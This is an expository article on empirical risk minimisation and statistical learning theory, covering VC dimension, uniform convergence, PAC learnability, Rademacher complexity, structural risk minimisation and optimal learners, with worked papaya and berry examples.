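# Empirical risk minimisation and the limits of what it guarantees for learned models

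## What it means to minimise average training loss

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. Statisticians used this rule long before it had a name, when they fitted lines to measurements by least squares. Engineers use an approximate form of it today to train neural networks, including large language models. The rule considers only the training examples, but people who use a model care about how well it predicts examples it was not trained on. Most of the theory of ERM concerns how performance on the two is related.

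### Definitions

An example $z=(x,y)$ consists of an input $x$, such as a photograph, and its label $y$, the correct output. A model $h$ turns an input into a prediction, and the loss $\ell(h,z)$ compares that prediction with the label. The simplest loss, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of models the learner can choose from. For a neural network of fixed design, $H$ contains one model for every setting of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers.

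The theory assumes that a single probability distribution $D$ generates all examples, and that each training example is a fresh draw from $D$, independent of the others. The learner does not know $D$. The population risk of a model is its expected loss on a new draw, and its empirical risk, or training loss, is its average loss on the $n$ training examples, which together form the sample $S$:

$$L_D(h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(h,z),\qquad L_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,z_i).$$

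The goal is to minimise population risk, but computing it requires knowing $D$, so ERM minimises empirical risk instead. A minimiser is any model in $H$ that attains the lowest empirical risk. There may be many, and ERM does not specify which to use. An approximate minimiser is a model in $H$ whose empirical risk is within a stated amount of that lowest value.

Two differences measure how well empirical risk substitutes for population risk. The generalisation gap of a model is its population risk minus its empirical risk. The excess risk is the population risk of the chosen model minus that of the best model in the class.

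### An example with ten papayas

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject through a newcomer to a Pacific island who must learn which papayas are tasty. Suppose that softness is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that a papaya is tasty with probability 0.8 if its softness is above 6 and 0.2 if it is below 6. The newcomer considers only rules of the form "tasty if the softness exceeds $t$", where $t$ is a whole number from 0 to 10, and counts errors with the zero-one loss.

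The newcomer tastes ten papayas. The tasty ones have softness 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 7.7 and 8.6, and the bad ones 0.7, 1.6, 2.4, 3.3 and 9.4. The population risk of threshold $t$ is $0.2+0.06\,|t-6|$, but the newcomer cannot know this.

| Threshold | Errors in the sample | Empirical risk | Population risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
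| 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

ERM returns threshold 4, which misclassifies only one training papaya, the one of softness 9.4. Its true risk is 0.32, while the best threshold, 6, has a true risk of 0.20, so the excess risk is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. Threshold 5 is only an approximate minimiser, with a training loss within 0.1 of the lowest, but it would do better than threshold 4 on the rest of the island's papayas. If $t$ could take any value, every threshold from 3.3 to just under 4.5 would tie for the lowest empirical risk.

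### Least squares, maximum likelihood and next-token prediction

Vapnik (1999) pointed out in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that several older methods are ERM with other losses. When the loss is the squared difference $(y-h(x))^2$, ERM is least squares, and the function with the lowest population risk gives, for each input, the average of the labels that occur with it.

In maximum likelihood estimation, the model is a probability distribution $p$, each example is an unlabelled observation $x$, and the loss is $-\log p(x)$. Minimising the sum of these losses is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the data, which is the product of the probabilities $p(x)$.

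Next-token prediction follows the same pattern. A language model receives a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text, as an adjustment of the weights $\theta$ that approximately minimises the average over the training text of

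$$-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k}).$$

The input is the context $x_{1:k}$ and the label is the token that followed it. Practitioners call this loss cross-entropy, which in general compares two distributions. Here, the target distribution puts all its probability on the one token that occurred. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows algebraically that every other term vanishes, leaving the negative log-likelihood of the text.

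*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that a language model's population risk, the expected next-token loss over a sequence, equals the entropy of the data distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to the model's. The divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they coincide. The entropy does not depend on the model, so it is the lowest population risk that even a perfect language model can reach, and it is above zero whenever text is partly unpredictable.

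The independence assumption fits this case less well. Examples from the same document are not independent draws, because one document can supply thousands of contexts and each longer context contains the shorter ones before it.

### The lookup table

If a language model could assign any next-token probabilities to each context independently, its training loss would be lowest when the probabilities for each context in the training text matched the observed frequencies of the tokens that followed. The minimiser would be a table of these frequencies, with no entries for contexts absent from the training text.

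Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the classification version of this problem, with labels 0 and 1. Their predictor stores every training input with its label. It returns the stored label for those inputs and 0 for any other. Its training error is zero on any sample in which no input has two different labels. No model can have a lower empirical risk, so this predictor is a minimiser in any class that contains it.

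The table almost always returns 0 on new data. If inputs vary continuously, so that a new one never repeats an old one, the population error is the share of unseen inputs labelled 1. In the textbook's example, inputs are spread evenly over a region of area 2, and those inside an inner square of area 1 have label 1. The population error is therefore 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. More data does not reduce the generalisation gap, which stays at 1/2 because even a million stored points cover no area.

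The table looks like something no sensible person would include in a class, but a familiar class contains it in disguise. Take the stored inputs $x_i$ with label 1 and form the polynomial

$$p(x)=-\prod_{i:\,y_i=1}\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2.$$

The polynomial $p(x)$ is zero at those inputs and negative everywhere else, so the rule "return 1 if $p(x)\ge 0$" is the lookup table. ERM over polynomials of unlimited degree may return it. The textbook's remedy is to restrict the class before looking at the data, and much of learning theory is about which restrictions suffice.

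### Three sources of error

A trained model can fall short because the class lacks a good model, because the sample was unrepresentative, or because the training procedure stopped short of the minimum. In 2007, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, wrote this as a sum. Let $h^*$ be the best predictor of any kind, $h_H$ the best in the class, $h_S$ the minimiser of the empirical risk and $\tilde h$ the model that training returns. Then

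$$L_D(\tilde h)-L_D(h^*)=\underbrace{L_D(h_H)-L_D(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L_D(h_S)-L_D(h_H)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L_D(\tilde h)-L_D(h_S)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Excess risk is the difference between the risk of the chosen model and that of the best model in its class. It is the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random draw of the training set.

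In the papaya example, the approximation error is zero because no predictor based on softness alone has lower risk than threshold 6. That threshold's risk of 0.20 comes from papayas that are equally soft but differ in taste, and it is not part of any of the three terms. The whole shortfall of 0.12 is estimation error.

Estimation error can be far worse than that. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine an island where 70% of papayas are tasty and a visitor who happens to taste only bad ones. If the visitor tastes five papayas, the chance of this is $0.3^5$, about 1 in 400. ERM may then return the rule that no papaya is tasty, which is wrong for 70% of the island's papayas.

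A larger class usually lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. Optimisation error is less predictable on any one sample. A procedure that stopped at threshold 5 would miss the minimum of the empirical risk, but its population risk would be 0.06 lower than the minimiser's, giving an optimisation error of −0.06. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that, because the empirical risk only approximates the population risk, there is little point in minimising it to many decimal places, and the computing time may be better used on more examples.

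### Why classifiers minimise a substitute for the error count

The newcomer could check all eleven thresholds one by one, but a network has too many possible weight settings to check them all. Training therefore adjusts the weights in small steps. The error count doesn't show which small changes to make, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few isolated points. For example, moving the papaya threshold from 3.5 to 3.6 changes no prediction in the sample.

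Most learning algorithms therefore minimise a different loss from the one their users care about. The usual reasons are that the target loss is too hard to minimise computationally or lacks the smoothness that optimisation procedures need (Zhong, 2025, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*). In classification, the common substitute is cross-entropy. The model produces a probability for each label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. A slight change in the weights changes the probabilities, and so the loss, only slightly, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow except at points where the gradient is zero.

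A model with a lower substitute loss can make more errors. On ten examples with two possible labels, a model that gives the correct label probability 0.51 every time makes no errors and has an average cross-entropy of 0.67. A second model gives the correct label probability 0.99 on nine examples and 0.4 on the tenth. It makes one error, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.10, so a procedure that minimises cross-entropy will select it over the first.

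Earlier theorists showed that, for a broad family of substitute losses, minimising the population value of the substitute also minimises the error rate in the limit. Those results assume a class that contains every function, and they do not cover approximate minimisers learned from finite samples. Zhong derives bounds that apply to a particular class and to approximate minimisers. For smooth substitutes, leaving aside a correction term that depends on the class, the bound on the excess error rate shrinks as the square root of the substitute's excess. Reducing the excess cross-entropy by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by a factor of only 10. Zhong also shows that some combinations of loss and class have no useful bound of this kind.

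### Gradient descent, Adam and Muon

The procedure that lowers the training loss is the optimiser. The basic one, gradient descent, starts from some initial weights $w_0$ and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L_S(w_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla L_S$ contains the slope of the training loss with respect to each weight. The step moves every weight downhill in proportion to its slope, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the move. Computing the gradient takes a pass through the entire training set.

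Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example, or in practice from a small batch, before each step. The steps are noisy but take little computation. Bottou and Bousquet compared this method with gradient descent for linear models with convex (bowl-shaped, single-minimum) losses. To come within $\rho$ of the lowest training loss, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows only with $\log(1/\rho)$, while the stochastic version's grows with $1/\rho$. But the computation per stochastic step does not depend on the size of the training set. When data are plentiful and computing time is limited, stochastic methods reach the lowest population risk of the methods compared, although they are the worst at minimising the training loss. These guarantees do not apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights.

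Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. It sets each weight's step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most common optimisers in deep learning.

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, $M$. This sum can be decomposed as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ give separate directions and $\Sigma$ gives their sizes. Muon moves the weights approximately along $UV^\top$, which gives every direction equal size. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found it about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW, a variant of Adam. PyTorch lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the language models whose developers have used Muon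 or a variant of it.

### Where the theory came from

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began developing the theory of ERM in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. For about three decades it remained a theoretical analysis of how to estimate functions from data. In the mid-1990s it led to practical algorithms called support vector machines.

Vapnik's 1999 overview sets out four questions for the theory. The first is under what conditions ERM is consistent, meaning that as the sample grows, both the population risk and the empirical risk of the minimiser converge to the lowest population risk in the class. The others are how fast they converge, how to control that speed, and how to build algorithms that control it.

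The last two questions matter because real samples are finite. Vapnik warned in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) that when examples are few relative to the capacity of the class, even zero training error does not guarantee a small probability of error. His answer to the question of consistency depends on whether the empirical risk approaches the population risk for every model in the class at once.

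## How a training average can stand in for the population average

For a bounded loss, ERM is consistent if and only if the largest amount by which any model's population risk exceeds its empirical risk shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Vapnik called his result the key theorem of learning theory. It excludes trivial classes, such as one in which a single model has the lowest loss on every possible example. The condition concerns the worst model in the class, even though ERM returns only one model, because nobody knows before the data arrive which model that will be.

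### One model fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a model $h$ before collecting any data. Its losses on the $n$ training examples are then independent draws whose expected value is the population risk. By the law of large numbers their average approaches that value eventually, but the law gives no rate. Hoeffding's inequality does. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

$$P\big(|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

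Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the empirical risk is within about 0.014 of the population risk. This holds for any distribution and any model, however complicated. The bound also explains why a test set works, because the model is already fixed when the test examples come in.

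The inequality does not apply to the model that ERM returns, because ERM picks that model for its low losses on this sample. Suppose 1,000 models predict by coin toss, so each is wrong half the time, and the sample has ten papayas. Each model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. If one does, ERM returns a model with a training loss of 0 and a population risk of 0.5.

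The lookup table is an extreme case of this. If someone had written down the same table before drawing the sample, its training error would have been close to 1/2, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

### A finite class

One remedy is to ask for more: every model in the class should have a small gap on the same sample. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the events "model $h$ has a gap above $\varepsilon$", it gives

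$$P\big(\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } |L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of models. Solving as before,

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 10.6 and the gap is at most about 0.023 for all 1,000 models at once. The limit for a single model is 0.014. A million models would raise it only to 0.030, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models. With ten examples and 1,000 models, the limit is 0.73, so the lucky coin-tosser does not contradict the formula.

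This property, that empirical and population risk are close for all models in the class at once, is uniform convergence. It takes very little to get from there to a guarantee for ERM. Let $h_S$ be a minimiser and $h_H$ the best model in the class. If every gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$L_D(h_S)\le L_S(h_S)+\varepsilon\le L_S(h_H)+\varepsilon\le L_D(h_H)+2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one uses the fact that no model has a lower empirical risk than $h_S$. The excess risk is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, or about 0.046 in the example. An approximate minimiser whose empirical risk is within $\alpha$ of the lowest has an excess risk of at most $2\varepsilon+\alpha$. The argument covers every minimiser, however the learner breaks ties.

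If the loss ranges from $a$ to $b$, the required number of examples scales with $(b-a)^2$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a model can assign the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Vapnik notes that for unbounded losses, no inequality of this type holds without further assumptions about the losses or the distribution.

### Infinite classes

If the papaya threshold $t$ can be any real number, the class is infinite and the bound above is useless. A crude fix, which *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the discretisation trick, is to count only the values of $t$ that a computer can store. With 64 bits there are at most $2^{64}$ thresholds, and 10,000 examples give a gap of at most 0.049. With 32 bits the bound on the gap falls to 0.036, even though the rules have hardly changed, so the number of models can't be quite the right thing to count.

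A better count is the number of different ways the models can label a given set of inputs. Ten papayas of different softness have 1,024 possible labellings, but threshold rules produce only 11 of them, because each labelling depends only on how many papayas lie above the threshold. The growth function $\tau_H(m)$ is the largest number of labellings that the models in $H$ can produce on any $m$ inputs. For threshold rules it is $m+1$.

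The proof that this count is enough uses an imaginary second sample of $n$ examples from the same distribution. Its average loss can stand in for the population risk, so it suffices to compare the averages on the two samples. Swapping the first example of one sample with the first example of the other changes no probabilities, and the same goes for every other pair, so the proof tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap. It then holds the $2n$ examples fixed and treats only the coins as random. Two models that label all $2n$ inputs alike also have the same losses on them. At most $\tau_H(2n)$ distinct cases remain, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound work on these as they did on a finite class. The largest gap in the class, averaged over samples, is then at most

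$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2\,\tau_H(2n)\big)}{n}}.$$

For thresholds and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.046, regardless of how many bits the computer uses. If the class can produce every labelling, $\tau_H(2n)=2^{2n}$ and the bound is above 1 for every $n$, so it is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out.

Between these extremes, the useful quantity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

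| Class | VC dimension | Why no larger set works |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | No threshold can accept a softer-scored "no" side: the lower of two points cannot be "yes" while the higher is "no" |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | Of three points, the outer two cannot be "yes" while the middle one is "no" |
| Upright rectangles in the plane | 4 | Of five points, a rectangle around the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the fifth |
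| Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions | $d+1$ | Any $d+2$ points split into two groups that no flat boundary can separate |
| Sine curves $\sin(\theta x)$, thresholded at zero | infinite | Sets of every size have all labellings, for suitable $\theta$ |

A threshold classifier cannot label a firm papaya tasty and a softer one bad. In most of these classes the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but the sine curves have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

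Sauer's lemma connects the VC dimension $d$ to the growth function:

$$\tau_H(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i},$$

which is at most $(em/d)^d$ once $m$ exceeds $d+1$. Up to $d$ inputs, the number of labellings can double with each new input. Beyond that it grows only as a power of $m$, and no class has a growth function in between, such as $2^{\sqrt m}$. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, so on 100 points they produce at most 166,751 of the roughly $10^{30}$ labellings. With 10,000 examples, their largest gap is at most 0.076 on average.

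### Why the class needs some restriction

A no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that no learner can do without a restricted class. For any learning rule for yes-or-no labels and any sample size $n$ smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, but the rule has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a model with a risk of at least 1/8.

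The proof picks $2n$ inputs, makes them equally likely, and considers all $2^{2n}$ ways of labelling them. The learner sees at most half of the inputs. For any input it has not seen, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, its error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2 and its overall error is at least 1/4, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. With $100n$ inputs, the expected error on the worst labelling is at least 0.495.

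Another learner would succeed on that labelling, for example ERM over a small class that contains it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning, but it does mean that a learner's success on a finite sample depends on some match between its assumptions and the problem. Choosing a class is one way of stating those assumptions.

The same proof works inside a restricted class if the class can label some set of $2n$ inputs in every way. The sample then gives the learner no information about the labels of the unseen half, since for each possible labelling of that half, some model in the class fits both it and the sample. A class of infinite VC dimension contains such a set for every $n$, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough.

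### The equivalence theorem

A class is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable, in the sense that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, if there is a learning rule that works as follows. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a sample size from which the rule returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model with an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$, and the same sample size works for every distribution.

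For yes-or-no classification with the zero-one loss, four properties of a class are equivalent:

- it has a finite VC dimension;
- it has uniform convergence, at a rate that holds for every distribution;
- every rule that returns a minimiser learns it;
- some rule learns it.

The arguments above form most of the proof. A finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence by Sauer's lemma, and uniform convergence makes every minimiser succeed by the $2\varepsilon$ argument. If every minimiser succeeds, then some rule succeeds, which requires the VC dimension to be finite by the no-free-lunch argument.

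The theorem implies that if any method can learn a class of yes-or-no classifiers given enough data, then ERM can too, whichever minimiser it returns. However, some learners need fewer examples than ERM. Similar results hold for regression with the squared or absolute loss, but not for every learning problem.

The number of examples needed depends on whether the problem is realisable, meaning that some model in the class makes no errors, or agnostic, meaning that the learner does not assume this. The sample sizes below hold up to constant factors, and $d$ is the VC dimension.

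| Case | At least | At most, with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | $\dfrac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Realisable | $\dfrac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$ | $\dfrac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$ |

Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes 100 times as many examples in the agnostic case, but only a little over ten times as many in the realisable case. The realisable case needs fewer because a perfect model exists, so a minimiser has zero training error. A model with a risk above $\varepsilon$ has zero training error on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the union bound then limits the minimiser's risk to about 0.001, compared with an excess risk of 0.046 in the agnostic case. For thresholds on a line, 369 examples are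 enough for a risk of at most 0.01 at the same confidence.

### Rademacher complexity

All these sample sizes have to cover the worst possible distribution, and real problems are often kinder. Rademacher complexity is a measure of the class that takes the actual sample into account. Give each training example a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Find the model whose losses agree best with the signs, and average the result over all draws of the signs:

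$$R_S(H)=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i)\Big].$$

The signs in effect split the sample at random into two parts, and the sum compares a model's losses on them. If some model always does much better on one part than on the other, training averages are a poor guide. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

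$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+2R_S(H)+4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With the zero-one loss, the complexity is 0 for a class of one model and 1/2 for a class that can label the sample in every possible way. A complexity of 1/2 makes the bound vacuous.

Suppose that papayas come in only ten degrees of softness, and that the class contains every binary function of softness. The class has infinite VC dimension over all real numbers, but on these ten values its models differ in at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways. With 10,000 examples, the Rademacher complexity is therefore at most 0.019. The learner does not need to know in advance that softness takes only ten values, because it can learn this from the sample.

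Rademacher complexity also shows that a class with many parameters can still generalise. For linear predictors with weights of norm at most $B$, inputs of norm at most $R$, and a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the complexity is at most $BR/\sqrt n$. With $B=R=1$ and 10,000 examples, the term $2R_S(H)$ is at most 0.02, whether the inputs have ten dimensions or ten million. The VC dimension of linear classifiers, by contrast, grows with every added input dimension.

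Vapnik shows that requiring classifiers to have a large margin can bring their VC dimension below $d+1$. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the least confidently classified training example, with the weights scaled to a fixed norm. Support vector machines build on this result.

### Letting the data choose the class

So far the learner has had to choose one class before seeing the data, and that choice has set the balance between approximation and estimation error. In structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, the learner uses the data to choose among several classes.

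The learner lists classes $H_1,H_2,\dots$ in advance and gives each a weight $w(k)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. Class $k$ gets a share $w(k)\,\delta$ of the tolerated failure probability $\delta$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in every class has a gap within the limit $\varepsilon_k$ for its class. SRM returns the model with the lowest $L_S(h)+\varepsilon_k$, the training loss plus a penalty for the class it comes from.

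Here is an invented case with three classes of equal weight, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence:

| Models in the class | Lowest training loss | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.174 |
| $10^6$ | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| $10^{30}$ | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.171 |

Empirical risk minimisation over all three classes together would return a model from the largest class, whereas structural risk minimisation returns one from the middle-sized class, with a guarantee that its population risk is at most 0.150.

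SRM can also handle some classes that are not learnable in Valiant's sense. Classifiers built from polynomials of degree $k$ in one variable have a VC dimension of $k+1$, so the class of all polynomial classifiers has infinite VC dimension. SRM can still come within $\varepsilon$ of the error of any given polynomial classifier, but the number of examples it needs depends on the polynomial, which the learner does not know beforehand. Even this weaker guarantee cannot extend to all yes-or-no functions when there are infinitely many inputs, because no list of classes, each with finite VC dimension, covers them all.

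Consistency is a still weaker requirement, which lets the sample size depend on the distribution too. It is so weak that, if the possible inputs form a countable list, a lookup table that stores the majority label for each input meets it, since a large enough sample will contain nearly all the inputs that are likely to come up. The textbook gives this as a reason to doubt that consistency guarantees are very useful.

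### What the theorems justify about simplicity

People often cite results like these in support of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. *Understanding Machine Learning* derives one version. Describe each model by a string of bits, such as a compressed computer program, in a language where no description is the beginning of another. Give a model with a description of $|h|$ bits the weight $2^{-|h|}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

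$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the penalty is 0.07 for a model of 100 bits and 0.22 for one of 1,000 bits. Of two models with the same training loss, the shorter has the better guarantee.

The language is arbitrary. A different one could give the long model 3 bits and the short model 100,000, which would reverse the preference. Both bounds are valid as long as the learner fixes the language before seeing the data. The guarantee comes from this commitment, and according to the textbook, no model is inherently better at generalising than another.

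Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces a similar point to Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that any set of models, even complicated polynomials, would get the same guarantee as an equally large set of simple ones. Sterkenburg therefore treats simplicity as a property of classes. A class is simple if it can fit few patterns, as measured by a low VC dimension. Simplicity is then justified as a means to an end, because anyone who wants the guarantees of ERM has to use a simple class. Taken to its extreme, this advice would leave a class with one model and nothing to learn, so knowledge of the problem has to limit how simple the class is.

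In a sequel also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to SRM, arguing that someone who wants such guarantees for a rich class should trade some fit to the data for simplicity. Part of the support is a new theorem that ERM cannot achieve SRM's weaker form of learnability on any class of infinite VC dimension. The proof takes a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way and flips a third of the labels at random. ERM then fits the flipped labels of inputs it has seen only once. Sterkenburg concedes that this does not rule out a third method that gets similar guarantees without trading fit for simplicity.

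The obvious objection is that the argument is circular, because SRM's guarantee is best when a good model is in an early class, and the learner chose the order of the classes. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for factual assumptions about the domain. On this view, a preference for low-degree polynomials is sound only where they describe the world well.

Sterkenburg replies that SRM is a strategy and, borrowing a remark from Peter Grünwald, that a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. The case for calling it clever is that SRM can lower the bound on the error a lot while risking only a small increase. With 100 nested classes of VC dimensions 1 to 100, SRM's bound is about 44% lower than the bound for ERM over the largest class if the best model is in class 25, and about 2% higher if the best model is only in class 100. The learner also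 gets a warning in the latter case, since SRM will return either a model with a high training loss or one from a late class.

This reply shows that one can sensibly use SRM without believing that the world is simple. It does not support the stronger claim that simple models are more likely to be true, which Sterkenburg does not make. The theorems would hold equally well for a learner who put ten very complicated polynomials in the first class. The argument also compares upper limits on the error, and the actual errors may be ordered differently. The 95% in such a guarantee describes the procedure before the sample is drawn, so it is not the probability that the particular model learned from that sample has a low risk. Sterkenburg leaves open how much of the argument applies to deep learning, where models from very rich classes can generalise well without any explicit penalty.

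## Classification problems where some minimisers need more data than others, or fail

With two labels and a finite VC dimension, every minimiser succeeds given enough data, but some can need more than others. With an unlimited number of labels, some minimisers can fail however much data they have, while others succeed.

### The logarithm in the realisable case

For the realisable case, Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, restates the classical guarantee with explicit constants. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that fits the sample has a population risk of at most

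$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(d\log_2\frac{2en}{d}+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For $d=10$, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 0.026. The best learners have a risk of order $d/n$, without the factor of $\log(n/d)$.

Some minimisers have a risk that exceeds $d/n$ by a logarithmic factor. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, illustrated here with invented numbers. An island has 2,000 kinds of berry, all equally common and all safe. The learner considers every rule that labels at most ten kinds poisonous, a class of VC dimension 10. After tests on 10,000 random berries, about 13 kinds are still untested. One minimiser labels ten of these poisonous. It makes no errors on the sample, but its population risk is 10/2,000 = 0.005, five times $d/n$.

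With $k$ kinds, about $ke^{-n/k}$ remain untested after $n$ tests. The risk $d/k$ is higher when $k$ is smaller, but at least $d$ kinds have to stay untested, so $k$ must be at least about $n/\ln(n/d)$. The risk can therefore reach roughly $(d/n)\ln(n/d)$.

Another minimiser labels every kind safe and makes no errors here. That option disappears if every rule in the class must label exactly ten kinds poisonous. Suppose also that the ten kinds that really are poisonous never turn up. About 13 safe kinds are also missing from the sample, and the data can't distinguish them from the poisonous ones. Any rule that fits the sample must label ten of these 23 kinds poisonous. Averaged over which ten are really poisonous, it mislabels between five and six safe kinds, for a risk of about 0.003. A learner not restricted to the class could label everything safe and make no errors on the berries that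 turn up.

Theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a model from the class, as ERM does. Høgsgaard notes that on some classes, every proper learner needs more data by a logarithmic factor.

### A majority vote of three minimisers

Split the sample into three equal parts, train a minimiser on each, and predict the label that at least two of them give. The vote is wrong on an input only if two of the voters are wrong there. Let $p_x$ be the probability that a minimiser trained on one part errs on input $x$. The parts are independent, so two given voters both err on $x$ with probability $p_x^2$. There are three pairs of voters, so

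$$\mathbb{E}[\text{risk of the vote}]\le 3\,\mathbb{E}_x[p_x^2],$$

while the expected risk of a single voter is $\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$.

In the berry example with at most ten kinds labelled poisonous, each part now has about 3,333 tests. A voter can err only on a kind missing from its part, and each kind is missing with probability 0.19. So $p_x$ is at most 0.19 and averages at most 0.005, and the vote's expected risk is at most 3 × 0.19 × 0.005, or about 0.003, however the minimisers break ties. If they pick their ten kinds at random from the untested ones, $p_x$ is 0.005 everywhere and the vote's risk is below 0.0001.

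Aden-Ali and colleagues turn this into a proof for any class by grouping inputs according to $p_x$. Inputs on which a minimiser errs with probability about $2^{-i}$ must be rare. If their total probability were much above $i2^i d/n$, the sample would contain so many of them that the classical guarantee, applied to those inputs alone, would imply a lower error rate. The group therefore adds at most about $i2^i\,d/n\times 2^{-2i}=i2^{-i}\,d/n$ to the average of $p_x^2$. These terms shrink fast enough to sum to a constant times $d/n$, but they would not shrink if $p_x$ were not squared.

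Theorists took decades to find a learner with the optimal rate. Steve Hanneke gave the first in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), building on work by Hans Simon. It is a majority vote of about $n^{0.79}$ minimisers, or roughly 1,500 for 10,000 examples. Each is trained on two thirds of the data, and the training sets overlap in a designed pattern. Kasper Green Larsen then showed in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging, a practical heuristic from 1996, also achieves the optimal rate. Bagging trains each voter on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, and about 230 voters are enough for 10,000 examples.

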